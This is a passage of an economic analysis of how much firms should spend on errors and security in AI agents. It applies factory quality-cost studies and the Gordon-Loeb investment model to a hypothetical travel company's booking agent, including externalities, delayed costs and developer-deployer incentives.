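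Practice reduces defects too. Levitt, List and Syverson studied a car plant that makes nearly 200,000 cars a year and found that the defect rate halved with each tenfold increase in the number of cars built so far, as reported in *Learning by Doing* (Picker, 2012). At that rate, defects at a plant with ten years of steady production would fall by only about 8% over the next three years, far less than the 40% at the median plant in the German, Austrian and Swiss sample. Practice therefore probably explains little of the improvement at long-established production lines, though it could explain nearly all of it at new ones. At the car plant, defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks, according to Chicago Booth.

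The samples are not typical of industry either. Plewa and colleagues used a questionnaire whose organizers recruited plants mainly through announcements in a professional magazine and offered each plant a report comparing it with the others. Managers already working on quality would have been the keenest to reply. Plewa and colleagues acknowledge that participants selected themselves and that the results are only correlations.

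These flaws can make quality spending look worse than it is, as well as better. Bloom and colleagues first ignored the random assignment in their experiment and compared changes in practices with changes in defects. Each additional percentage point of the recommended practices was associated with 0.6% fewer defects, a result that was not statistically significant. When they used the random assignment, the effect was about 2% and significant. The consultants had noticed that plants with worsening quality were often the most eager to adopt the practices, which would hide some of the benefit in a simple comparison. A company that hires inspectors after a bad year has the same problem when it tries to judge whether they helped.

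All of these studies include only costs that the company itself records. For external failures, the German-speaking plants reported warranty claims, returned goods and the related paperwork. They did not count sales lost when customers quietly went elsewhere, so the most profitable level of quality spending may have been higher than their accounts suggested. The studies also leave out the customers' own losses, so they cannot show whether spending was adequate for society.

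The record studies still give good reason to doubt that better quality usually raises total cost. But the case for widespread private underinvestment rests mostly on the textile trial and on surveys showing how few companies measure their quality costs. A company that has never added up its failure costs may well be spending too little on quality, but there is much less reason to presume this of one that has tracked them for years.

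### What carries over to AI agents

Like a production line, a booking agent does the same kind of task many times, so removing one cause of error keeps preventing errors. The travel company's 1,000,000 tasks a year also let it measure the effect of a control much more cheaply than a factory could. Bloom and colleagues needed two years and $1.3 million to study 20 plants, whereas the travel company could show its confirmation screen to a random half of its customers for one month. It would expect about 417 errors without the screen and 333 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It could then calculate the number of errors prevented per dollar, which most of the factory studies could only infer.

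Keeping records is also cheap, because software can log every step the agent takes. But records achieve little by themselves. Nearly all the textile plants had them, and few used them. An agent's log can also fail to reveal a mistake. A mender can see a hole in the cloth, but the log of a booking for March 12 looks normal even if the customer wanted March 19. The company finds out only if the customer complains or an employee compares the booking with the original request.

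Evidence from the car plant suggests that a firm may keep some of what it has learned when it changes AI models. When the plant's second shift started work, its workers had fewer defects than the first shift had at its own start. Levitt, List and Syverson infer that much of the know-how was in the plant's equipment and organization rather than in particular workers. A deployer likewise keeps its test cases and its list of past errors when it replaces the model, although instructions it wrote to get around the old model's weaknesses may become useless.

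Factory evidence is a poor guide where someone is trying to make the agent fail, because factory defects don't adapt to prevention. If a mill finds a way to prevent 80% of its torn rolls, it can expect roughly the same result next year. But if the travel company blocks 80% of the web pages that carry planted instructions for its agent, attackers will drop the versions that fail and copy the ones that work. The company may have to keep spending just to keep its losses from rising, in which case steady spending with steady losses would not be a sign of waste.

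The studies also provide little evidence about rare, very large losses, such as the customer database leak, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $5 million. Plewa and colleagues analyzed 408 annual reports of quality costs. If every plant had faced a similar risk, about four of the reports would have included such a loss, too few to show whether prevention made it rarer. The evidence that quality spending pays comes almost entirely from costs that occur every week, such as scrap, rework and warranty claims. It therefore supports spending to reduce an agent's everyday booking errors much better than it supports any particular budget for preventing a leak.

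## How externalized harm changes the right amount to spend

Company records of quality costs leave out the losses that errors cause for everyone else. A model from the economics of computer security can include those losses. Its best-known result is that a firm should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on protection. This limit holds only under certain conditions, and a firm that counts only its own losses when applying it can end up ruling out spending that would benefit society.

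### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. Let v, the vulnerability, be the chance that an attack succeeds given the protection the firm already has. If the firm spends nothing more, it expects to lose v·L.

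If the firm spends z dollars more, an attack succeeds with probability S(z, v), the breach function. Gordon and Loeb assume that S(z, 0) = 0, so information that nobody can breach stays safe at any budget, and that S(0, v) = v, so the risk stays at v if the firm spends nothing more. They also assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before, and that enough spending brings the risk as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero.

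The firm's net gain, (v − S(z, v))·L − z, is largest when one more dollar of spending reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. This is the same condition that gave the travel company's private optimum. If even the first dollar reduces expected loss by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

To get numbers, Gordon and Loeb need a formula for S. One family they use is v/(1 + αz)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. With β = 1, the best budget is

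z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α.

The travel company's loss curve belongs to this family, with α = 0.00001 and an expected loss of $400,000. αvL is therefore 4, and the formula gives $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb show that 25% is the maximum for any curve with β = 1. For higher values of β, and for their second family of curves, v^(αz + 1), the limit is 1/e, or about 37%.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* derives the same square-root form for firms that deploy AI. For each unit of AI it deploys, a firm should spend √(λθ) − 1 on defence, where θ is the AI's capability and λ is the size of the loss from a breach. If λθ is 1 or less, it should spend nothing. A firm that loses little from its own breaches can therefore serve its own interests by spending nothing on AI security, however much those breaches harm others.

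### When the 37% limit holds

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proves that the limit holds for every breach function that is log-convex in spending. A breach function is log-convex if each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the previous dollar did.

Suppose the firm spends its optimum z* and still expects to lose R. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a share 1/R of the remaining loss. Because the expected loss is log-convex in spending, every earlier dollar removed at least that share of the loss remaining at that point. The expected loss before any spending must therefore have been at least R·e^(z*/R). If y = z*/R, the optimal budget is at most a fraction y·e^(−y) of that original loss, and y·e^(−y) is never larger than 1/e.

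Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. If one check stops half of all attacks and an independent check stops half of the rest, a quarter get through. A firm that can buy any quantity of each of many such protections gets a log-convex curve by buying the most cost-effective ones first.

Controls on AI agents often aren't independent, but that doesn't always violate log-convexity. For example, two monitoring tools built on the same AI model will tend to miss the same errors, so the second removes a smaller percentage of the risk than the first. Controls that work only in combination can violate log-convexity. Detailed logs prevent nothing until the company pays someone to read them, so paying the reader can remove a much larger percentage of the risk than paying for the logs.

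Fixed costs can also push the right amount to spend above the limit, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. Suppose the travel company had to pay $60,000 for a testing system before any of its other safety spending had an effect. It would then spend $160,000 on safety, or 40% of its expected loss. Its total cost, including the remaining expected loss, would be $360,000, which is still less than the $400,000 it would expect to lose if it spent nothing.

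Gordon and Loeb left open whether 1/e was a universal limit for functions that meet their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it is not. The counterexample starts with a threat that a firm can remove completely by spending b. If the firm spends z, the breach probability is v·(1 − z/b)^k when z is below b and zero otherwise. This violates the assumption that the risk never reaches zero, but Willemson shows how to replace the end of the curve so that it meets all the original assumptions and has the same optimum.

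With k just above 2, the optimum can be just under half of the expected loss. If $400,000 of spending would eliminate the travel company's errors entirely, the company would spend almost $200,000 and accept a remaining loss of about $100,000. Dropping a technical condition about the second derivative allows k to be lower still, and the optimum can then approach 100% of the expected loss. At k = 1.1, it can reach 79%. Returns hardly diminish when k is this low, so if the first dollar is worth spending, most of the others are too.

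When Willemson returned to the model in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, there was little evidence about which curve describes real security spending. One Japanese study of email viruses had found that Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves fit better than their first, but it had compared only those two. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, accepts that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's conditions do not hold.

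The guide also describes a procedure that doesn't depend on the rule. A firm estimates the value and vulnerability of each set of information, then asks whether another $1 million spent protecting it would save more than $1 million. The firm still has to estimate how well its next control will work, and the guide offers no sure way to do this.

### Adding the losses of others

In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the model to include harm to outsiders. To find the social optimum, they replaced the firm's own loss with the sum of its loss and everyone else's.

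In their example, a breach costs the firm $400,000, and the firm's best budget is $60,000. If the breach also costs others $400,000, the social optimum is $126,274. The firm therefore spends 52% less than the social optimum even when it chooses the best budget for itself. Doubling the loss more than doubles the best budget here because no spending is justified until the loss passes a threshold.

They say in their abstract that counting outsiders' losses raises the optimal budget by at most 37% of the expected external loss, but their proof supports the claim that the total socially optimal budget is at most 37% of the total expected loss. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) repeats the abstract's claim, whereas *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives a limit for the total budget.

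A counterexample using the paper's own breach function shows that the abstract's version of the limit is false. Let v = 0.64 and α = 0.00001, and suppose a breach costs the firm L = $156,250. Then αvL is exactly 1 and the firm should spend nothing. If the breach also costs others $78,125, the total loss is $234,375 and the best budget rises from zero to $22,474. That increase is 45% of the expected external loss, which is 0.64 × $78,125, or $50,000. The new budget is only 15% of the total expected loss, well within the limit that the paper does prove.

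The increase can be even larger. For a firm on the threshold of spending, the formula implies that an extra dollar of expected loss justifies β/(β + 1) dollars of extra spending, or 50 cents when β = 1 and 90 cents when β = 9. Counting outsiders' losses therefore raises justified spending most at firms that have almost enough reason to spend but currently spend nothing. A regulator who treated 37% as the ceiling would set spending about $4,100 too low for the firm in the counterexample.

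Outsiders' losses can also change which risks are worth reducing. On Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect, so a firm may sensibly leave it unprotected. With L = $400,000 and α = 0.00001, spending pays only if the vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. If losses to others raised L to $1,000,000, spending would pay from about 0.03 to 0.89, so protecting some information could be worthwhile for society even though it wasn't for the firm.

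### The travel company's social optimum

With no safety spending, the travel company's errors cost it and outsiders $1,000,000 a year together. On the same curve as before, the total cost to everyone is

z + 1,000,000/(1 + z/100,000),

which is lowest at z = $216,228. This is the social optimum, and it is more than twice the private optimum of $100,000. Errors would fall from 5,000 a year to about 3,160.

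Moving from the private to the social optimum would make the company about $42,700 a year worse off and outsiders about $110,300 better off, for a combined gain of about $67,500. The company has no financial reason to make this change unless something, such as liability, makes it pay for more of the harm.

The socially optimal amount to spend is 54% of the company's own expected loss, so a company that capped its budget at 37% of that loss, about $147,000, would spend too little for society. The 37% limit still holds if the company counts everyone's losses, because the social optimum is only 22% of the total expected loss.

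The table shows how the answer changes with the loss to outsiders. The company's own loss stays at $40 per error.

| Outsiders' loss per error | Social optimum | Share of the company's own expected loss | Errors left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | 25% | 5,000 |
| $30 | $164,575 | 41% | 3,780 |
| $60 | $216,228 | 54% | 3,162 |
| $120 | $300,000 | 75% | 2,500 |
| $360 | $532,456 | 133% | 1,581 |

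Once outsiders lose more than about $21 per error, the socially optimal amount to spend is more than 37% of the company's own expected loss. In the last row, it exceeds the company's entire expected loss from doing nothing.

A rough estimate of outsiders' losses is much better than none. Suppose an investigator believes that outsiders lose $30 per error when they really lose $60. The budget based on that estimate, $164,575, would cost everyone together about $10,000 a year more than the best budget. Ignoring outsiders' losses altogether would cost $67,500 a year more than the best budget.

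### A 37% cap for AI agents

Darapaneni and colleagues apply the Gordon-Loeb limit to AI agents. They recommend that a company spend no more than a third of its agents' expected harm on human review, emergency stops, records of what the agents did, and similar controls. They call spending more than that "over-insuring".

The rule is unclear about whose harm counts. Elsewhere, the book adds up the harm to every party an action reaches. If the same total applies here, the travel company's cap is about $333,000, well above the social optimum. But a finance director would probably apply the rule only to losses in the company's accounts. The cap would then be about $133,000, and the company could cite it as a reason to refuse spending that society needs.

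In their model of human review, the best amount to spend can also exceed the cap of one-third of expected harm. In the case where the company should leave only 8% of actions unreviewed, the expected harm with no review is twice the cost of reviewing everything. Reviewing the other 92% therefore costs 46% of that harm. If the company stayed within the cap, it would review only two-thirds of its actions, and its total cost would be about 8% higher.

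The cap fails here for the same reason as in Willemson's counterexample. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, so harm reaches zero at a finite budget, when people review everything. Harm is not log-convex in review spending because the last reviews remove a larger percentage of the remaining harm than the first ones. Real reviewers miss errors, which makes the cap more plausible, but a company can still eliminate some errors completely by withholding a permission.

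It would be safer to treat 37% as a reason to recheck a budget than as a cap. It is also a poor target, because the best budget is often much lower even where the limit holds. A company that always spent 37% of its expected loss would buy some controls that save less than they cost.

### Agents also benefit outsiders

Counting only the harm leaves out the benefits to customers. A customer may get a cheaper trip or save an evening of searching, and the company collects only part of that value. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a full account would subtract such benefits from the harm.

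The objection is right about how widely to use agents. If outsiders gain more from an agent's successes than they lose from its errors, a firm may use it too little, even if the firm isn't charged for the errors. But the firm may still spend too little on preventing those errors. A customer whose booking goes wrong usually loses the benefit of a good booking too. If a successful booking is worth $5 to outsiders beyond what they pay, and an error destroys that value on top of the losses already counted, preventing the error saves $105 instead of $100, and the socially optimal spending rises to about $224,000.

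The benefits count against safety spending when the controls discourage people from using the agent. Suppose the extra $116,228 of spending needed to reach the social optimum slows bookings enough that some customers give up. Each lost booking costs outsiders $5 of benefit but avoids about 32 cents of expected error losses. The $67,500 combined gain disappears if about 14,400 customers, or 1.4% of the total, abandon their bookings. This leaves out the company's lost profit, so the true threshold would be lower. A control that customers never notice, such as better testing before release, wouldn't drive them away.

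### Attackers who adapt or move on

Security spending can also harm others. If the travel company blocks web pages that carry planted instructions, attackers may try the same trick on a competitor's agent instead. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) reports the general result from earlier work that firms spend too little on security that benefits others and too much on security that harms them.

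Blocking an attack saves the travel company $40 and outsiders $60. If a share d of the blocked attacks succeed elsewhere and cause the same $100 total loss, everyone together saves only 100·(1 − d) dollars per blocked attack. Once d is above 60%, that is less than the company's own $40, so the company has a reason to spend too much on the control.

Preventing an error can shift it to a rival only if someone causes the error on purpose. When a travel company prevents a booking for the wrong week, that error does not move to a rival. Security can also protect others, because a hijacked agent can attack websites and spread malicious instructions to other agents. Lelarge finds that this benefit leads firms in a network to spend too little, since each would like to rely on the others' precautions. In some cases, a firm's incentive to protect itself falls as more firms protect themselves.

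Attackers who respond to defences also change how much spending is best for the firm itself. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm cannot influence the chance of an attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) instead models an attacker who weighs costs and benefits. The defender's best budget can then be as high as the full potential loss, and can jump from nothing to everything as the system's vulnerability changes. Over broad ranges of vulnerability, the Gordon-Loeb budget is too low to defend the system. A firm may need to spend a lot to deter an attack, and spending slightly less may achieve little.

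### When nobody knows the expected loss

All of these calculations start from an expected loss, which is hard to estimate if a few very large losses make up most of it. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because they assume that the firm is risk-neutral (it cares only about the average outcome), which they consider unrealistic when a single loss could be immense.

Suppose a leak of the travel company's customer database costs at least $1 million, and the size of the loss follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model for losses that are occasionally extreme. If the distribution's tail exponent is 1.5, the median leak costs about $1.6 million and the average leak costs $3 million. If the exponent is 1.1, the median rises only to about $1.9 million, but the average rises to $11 million. The company could not tell the two cases apart from a handful of past leaks. With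 a 1% chance of a leak each year, the 37% limit would be about $11,000 in the first case and $40,000 in the second. If the exponent is 1 or lower, the average loss is infinite, so the limit no longer caps spending.

How often attacks happen is uncertain too. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In one simulation, this effect raises the long-run average from 27 attacks per period to 67.5. A firm that estimated its risk from a quiet spell would therefore spend too little.

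Callegaro and colleagues find that a firm does significantly better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by fixing it in advance. They also suspect that losses are larger during bursts of attacks, but they leave this out of the model for lack of public data on cyber losses. A firm that deploys AI agents faces similar bursts if a planted instruction works once and other attackers copy it.

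The square-root formula softens the effect of errors in the expected loss. On the travel company's curve, an estimate of the total loss that is four times too high leads to a budget about 2.5 times the social optimum. But an estimate four times too low cuts the budget from $216,000 to about $58,000. The company and outsiders together would then lose about $158,000 a year more than necessary, which is more than twice the cost of ignoring outsiders altogether.

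## Why firms discount failures that are delayed or never seen

A company can underestimate even its ordinary, frequent losses, because some arrive late and others never appear in its accounts. Suppose the manager who sets the travel company's safety budget counts only half of its failure costs, or $20 per error instead of $40. The manager would then choose a budget of $41,421 a year, below the private optimum of $100,000. Errors would rise from 5,000 to about 7,070 a year, and the company's total annual cost would rise from $300,000 to $324,264.

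At $60 per error, the extra errors from this mistake cost outsiders about $124,000 a year, five times the company's own extra cost. Outsiders would therefore gain the most from a better estimate, but they have no part in setting the budget.

### Nobody sees the failures that prevention stops

With a $100,000 budget, the travel company's records show 5,000 errors, but not the other 5,000 that the spending prevented. The company can estimate how many frequent errors a control prevents by withholding it from some customers at random, as with the confirmation screen. This doesn't work for rare errors such as the database leak, because the company will probably go years without a leak whether or not it pays to reduce the risk.

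Promotions can make this worse. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil. Most of the organizations rewarded people who rescued troubled projects at the last minute over people whose work kept projects out of trouble. The rescuers rose to senior posts, where they were likely to favor others like themselves. The evidence comes from interviews and case histories, which help explain why prevention goes unrewarded but don't measure how often this happens.

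Safety projects also compete for money with projects that raise revenue. A dollar saved is worth as much to the company as a dollar of extra profit, but it is harder to see. Raising the travel company's safety budget from $41,421 to $100,000 would cost $58,579 and save $82,843 a year. Suppose an advertising campaign at the same price would bring in $70,000 of profit before its own cost. Safety is the better use of the money, but the manager who counts half of the failure costs expects to save only $41,421. That is less than the safety project costs, so the manager chooses the campaign.

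The campaign's profit is also partly guesswork, since some of those customers would have booked anyway, but its bookings appear in a sales report. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) reports that security managers usually do some form of cost-benefit analysis, but sometimes without putting a number on the benefits. It also lists reasons to spend that don't depend on visible savings, including regulation, customers' demands and cheaper insurance. If a large customer requires a control, the manager does not have to prove that it prevented anything.

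### Costs that arrive after the budget year

Suppose $20 of the $40 that each error costs the travel company comes immediately, as refunds and staff time, and the other $20 comes a year later, when the customer books elsewhere. Ordinary discounting has little effect. At an interest rate of 10%, the $40 is worth about $38 today, and the best safety budget is about $95,000. But a manager whose bonus depends only on this year's accounts has no reason to count the second $20, and sets the budget at $41,421.

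The harm from cutting prevention is delayed in the same way. Repenning and Sterman describe supervisors who put off maintenance and enjoyed a "grace period" before the machines broke down. During that period, they saved money and got more output because they didn't stop the machines for servicing.

Suppose the travel company also has a grace period. It halves its safety budget to $50,000, but errors stay at 5,000 for the first year because the existing tests and instructions still work, so it saves $50,000. From the second year, errors rise to 6,667, and the extra failure costs exceed the yearly saving by $16,667. The company is still ahead in total after three years and falls behind only in the fifth, so a manager who changes jobs after three years appears to have cut costs successfully. For a company that expects to stay in business indefinitely, the cut is a mistake at any interest rate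 below 33%.

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers often draw the wrong lesson from experience. In their example, a manager who thinks workers are slacking demands six more hours of output per person each week. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. Output rises. The manager cannot see where the hours came from, so concludes that pressure works and overestimates its effect by a factor of three. When quality later declines, the manager blames the workers again and applies more pressure.

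They call the result a capability trap. Staff who spend all day fixing problems have no time to remove the causes, so the problems multiply. At the travel company, employees who rebook customers all day would have no time to find out why the agent keeps choosing the wrong week.

### Financial pressure and accidents

If companies neglect safety because its benefits are slow and hard to see, they should neglect it most when money is short. Researchers have tested this mainly with data on injuries and accidents, because companies generally don't track what they spend on safety.

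Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces to the finances of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt was higher by about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the following year. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to later debt, so the injuries probably did not cause the borrowing. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against treating this as strong evidence of cause and effect.

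They therefore looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 tax holiday let US firms bring foreign profits home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35%. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt firms whose loans happened to fall due then. Changes in the oil price affected how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses, although this test covered only 19 firms. All three tests broadly supported the same conclusion. The estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%.

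Lenders may add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened when creditors gained influence over firms that had broken the terms of their loans.

Profit targets can also put pressure on managers, even at a company that is not short of cash. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast for late 2004 by one cent. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts, which are more likely to have strained to reach them, with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The injury rate was about 12% higher at the firms that met or just beat the forecast, according to Caskey and Ozel's own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

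Among the 868 firms sampled, about 1 in 24 employees at the typical workplace of an on-target firm had a recorded injury, compared with 1 in 27 elsewhere, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injuries at on-target firms were higher when output per worker rose and when discretionary spending fell, which suggests that employees worked faster and firms cut training or supervision. The gap between on-target firms and others was smaller in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and among firms that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers apparently paid more attention to injuries when the costs were harder to overlook.

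An older study, Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), covered 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which is evidence against the idea that good managers simply produce both profits and safety. Small airlines showed the strongest link, and the largest showed none, possibly because regulators left the largest less freedom to cut back on safety.

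A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal. Each 10% deviation in either direction was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. This fits Caskey and Ozel's results better than Rose's, since an airline that has already missed its goal by a wide margin gains little from cutting corners. Rose's model allowed only for a steady rise or fall in accidents as profits grew, so it would not have revealed this pattern.

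Some of these cuts may have been sensible for the firms. Suppose the travel company is so short of cash that each dollar it keeps this year saves it $1.40 elsewhere, perhaps by avoiding an expensive loan. Its best safety budget then falls from $100,000 to about $69,000, and its errors rise by 18%. An injury study would include the equivalent extra injuries, but it couldn't be used to tell whether the manager had made a mistake. The results on earnings targets are better evidence of a mistake, because beating a forecast by a cent does little for the business itself. Even so, a manager may be protecting shareholders from a fall in the share price.

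For AI agents, the evidence suggests looking at how deployers behave in a financially bad quarter. A manager can immediately cut monthly spending on monitoring and human review, and the resulting errors may take longer to notice than a worker's injury. US employers covered by the workplace safety law must keep a log of serious injuries, but the travel company would have a comparable log of wrong bookings only if it chose to keep one.

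### Near misses and cheap failures

A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but, by luck, did not. It should warn managers of a danger before serious harm occurs, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers judge near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, concludes from this research in *Interpreting Near Misses* that people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming.

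Suppose the travel company's agent attaches the customer database to an outgoing email three times a year, and each time there is a one in ten chance that the message reaches a stranger. At $5 million per leak, the expected loss is $1.5 million a year, thirty times the $50,000 that a 1% risk implies. Yet the company has a 73% chance of finishing the year without a leak, and its manager might take that clean record as proof that the system is safe.

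The reassurance is justified if a filter blocked the three messages and reliably stops any email with the database attached. But if the messages failed only because the agent mistyped the address, they are evidence that a leak is coming. The manager has to find out why the messages failed, and few people will take the time to do that when no one was harmed.

Firms give real failures more attention when they are expensive. Shaikh and Siponen used 722 responses to a UK government survey from 2018 to 2020. Firms described their most disruptive security breach of the past year and how they responded. With each step up a twelve-step cost scale, the odds that a firm increased its security spending rose by about 27%.

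Even so, only about 4% of the 722 firms, roughly 30, increased their spending after their worst breach. The estimates imply about a one-in-eight chance of an increase after a breach that cost between £100,000 and £500,000. Most of the breaches cost much less, and a firm can often respond to a cheap one by changing a password or a software setting, so the low figure doesn't prove underinvestment. Shaikh and Siponen also cite interviews in which security decision-makers said that firms prefer to leave things as they are until an incident happens.

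The cost of a breach mattered more to spending decisions when someone outside the firm had discovered it. In those cases, each step up the cost scale raised the odds of extra spending by about 69%, compared with about 12% when the firm had found the breach itself. Shaikh and Siponen explain the difference by saying that a firm has reason to doubt its own defences if it needs an outsider to find its breach. The comparison is fragile because it rests on the 30 or so firms that spent more, and it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

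A company that already estimated its risk well would not need to change its budget after one ordinary failure. If a costly breach leads it to spend more, either the breach revealed something new or the old budget was too low. Companies learn from failures especially slowly when an agent's errors cost them little and are hard for customers to notice, because neither financial losses nor complaints will prompt a review.

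### When waiting is rational

Managers who spend little on security may be right about their own company's losses. Richardson, Smith and Watson, writing for LSE Business Review, report that companies with data breaches later had about the same sales growth and return on assets as similar companies without them. Apart from a brief dip in the share price, they found substantial differences only after rare catastrophes. They quote a Sony security executive who refused to spend $10 million to avoid a possible loss of $1 million. The executive is right if $1 million is the most the company could lose, but a manager may mistake the cost of an ordinary breach for the maximum and overlook the catastrophes.

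A company can also have good reason to delay spending that would probably pay off. If it cannot recover the money and expects to learn more soon, waiting lets it avoid paying for something it turns out not to need. Economists call this ability to wait a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy later.

The $90,000 project to rebuild how the travel company's agent reads dates is an example. It would prevent 1,000 errors and save the company $40,000 a year. Suppose the company plans five years ahead, and there is a 50% chance that a new AI model will eliminate these errors after the first year. Ignoring interest, the choices are worth:

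| Choice | Expected gain to the company | Expected gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Start the project now | $30,000 | $210,000 |
| Wait a year, then start if the errors persist | $35,000 | $155,000 |

The company should wait, even though starting now would also pay. Waiting gives it a 50% chance of saving the $90,000, worth $45,000 on average, and costs it only one year's savings of $40,000. But the year of waiting costs society as a whole $100,000, so for society the project should start now. A company can therefore be rational to delay and still invest less than would be best for society.

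Rapid progress in AI gives firms more reason to wait, since a new model may soon make an expensive control unnecessary. But deployers also tend to give better models more work. If a new model halves the travel company's error rate and the company gives it twice as many tasks, the number of errors stays the same, so the controls are still worth having.

The argument for waiting is weakest for errors that can repeat many times before anyone notices. The travel company's agent handles about 2,740 tasks a day. If a software update made it mishandle 5% of them and nobody noticed for 30 days, it would make about 4,100 errors, which would cost the company about $164,000. That is nearly as many errors as the company expects in a year at its private optimum.

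Suppose a $90,000 monitoring system would catch such a fault after one day, and there is again a 50% chance that next year's model will make the system unnecessary. Waiting still saves $45,000 on average, but it makes sense for the company only if the chance of such a fault during the year is below about 28%, and for everyone together only if that chance is below about 11%. Without monitoring, the company may also learn little while it waits, because a year with no reported faults could mean either that the agent works well or that customers haven't noticed its mistakes.

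Many controls for agents are also easy to reverse, so delaying them gains little. The company can remove a spending cap in minutes if the cap proves unnecessary, and it can hire reviewers for just a month. Deployment is often harder to undo, because the company cannot take back a leaked database or a nonrefundable booking. If the company first gave the updated agent only 1% of its tasks, the same fault would cause about 41 errors in 30 days and cost about $1,600.

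## Model developers, deployers and the effect of competition

The travel company's agent runs on a developer's model. If the developer makes the model safer, every deployer that uses it benefits, whereas better tests and instructions at the travel company make only its own agent safer. Each firm can hope that the other will do the safety work.

Suppose 20 travel companies run agents on the same model, and each agent makes 1,000 errors a year because the model misreads dates. As before, each company could fix its own agent for $90,000 and save $40,000 a year. The developer could fix the model for all of them for $1,000,000. If the companies plan three years ahead, each will pay for its own fix, and together they will spend $1,800,000, which is $800,000 more than the developer's fix would cost. The developer's fix is therefore worth $1,800,000 to them, but if the developer can raise its fees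 by only half of that, it will collect $900,000 and lose $100,000.

If the companies plan only two years ahead, fixing the dates is worth $80,000 to each of them, which is less than each would spend to fix them itself. The developer could then collect only $800,000 for a fix that costs it $1,000,000, so nobody fixes the dates. Over two years, the errors cost the companies $1,600,000 and outsiders $2,400,000, a total of four times the cost of the developer's fix.

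### A model of the supply chain

Tsoy models this problem with one developer and several competing deployers, and also uses travel agencies as an example. The firms make their decisions in four stages, and each firm anticipates the later ones:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
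4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

A deployer will pay more for a safer model, but the developer has already paid for its training when the two firms negotiate. The developer therefore bears that whole cost but gets only part of the deployer's gain from using the model. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

Tsoy measures safety investment by the number of examples a firm collects for safety training. A deployer's best number is

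k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k* | Examples the deployer collects itself |
| k_m | Total protection the deployer wants, measured in its own examples |
| n | Examples the developer collects, counted so that n = 1 means no extra training |
| ρ | How well the developer's examples carry over to the deployer's task, between 0 and 1 |
| b | How much avoidable errors add to the deployer's cost per sale before any extra training |
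| β | How quickly errors fall as examples accumulate |
| λ | The deployer's cost per example |
| A | How much profit the deployer loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit |

The deployer wants k_m examples' worth of protection and collects whatever the developer has not already supplied. (Errors fall along one of the curves that Gordon and Loeb use for security breaches.) Suppose k_m is 10,000 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer collects 1,000,000 examples, they are worth 1,000 of the deployer's own, and the deployer collects the other 9,000. If the developer collects 4,000,000, they are worth 2,000, and the deployer collects only 8,000, so the agent is exactly as safe as before. More work by the developer makes agents safer only once it supplies more than k_m by itself, when deployers no longer collect any examples.

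### Deployers spend more than their industry wants

In this model, errors raise a deployer's costs, so a deployer with fewer errors can sell more and take business from its rivals. Much of that deployer's gain is a loss for the others. Competing deployers therefore invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

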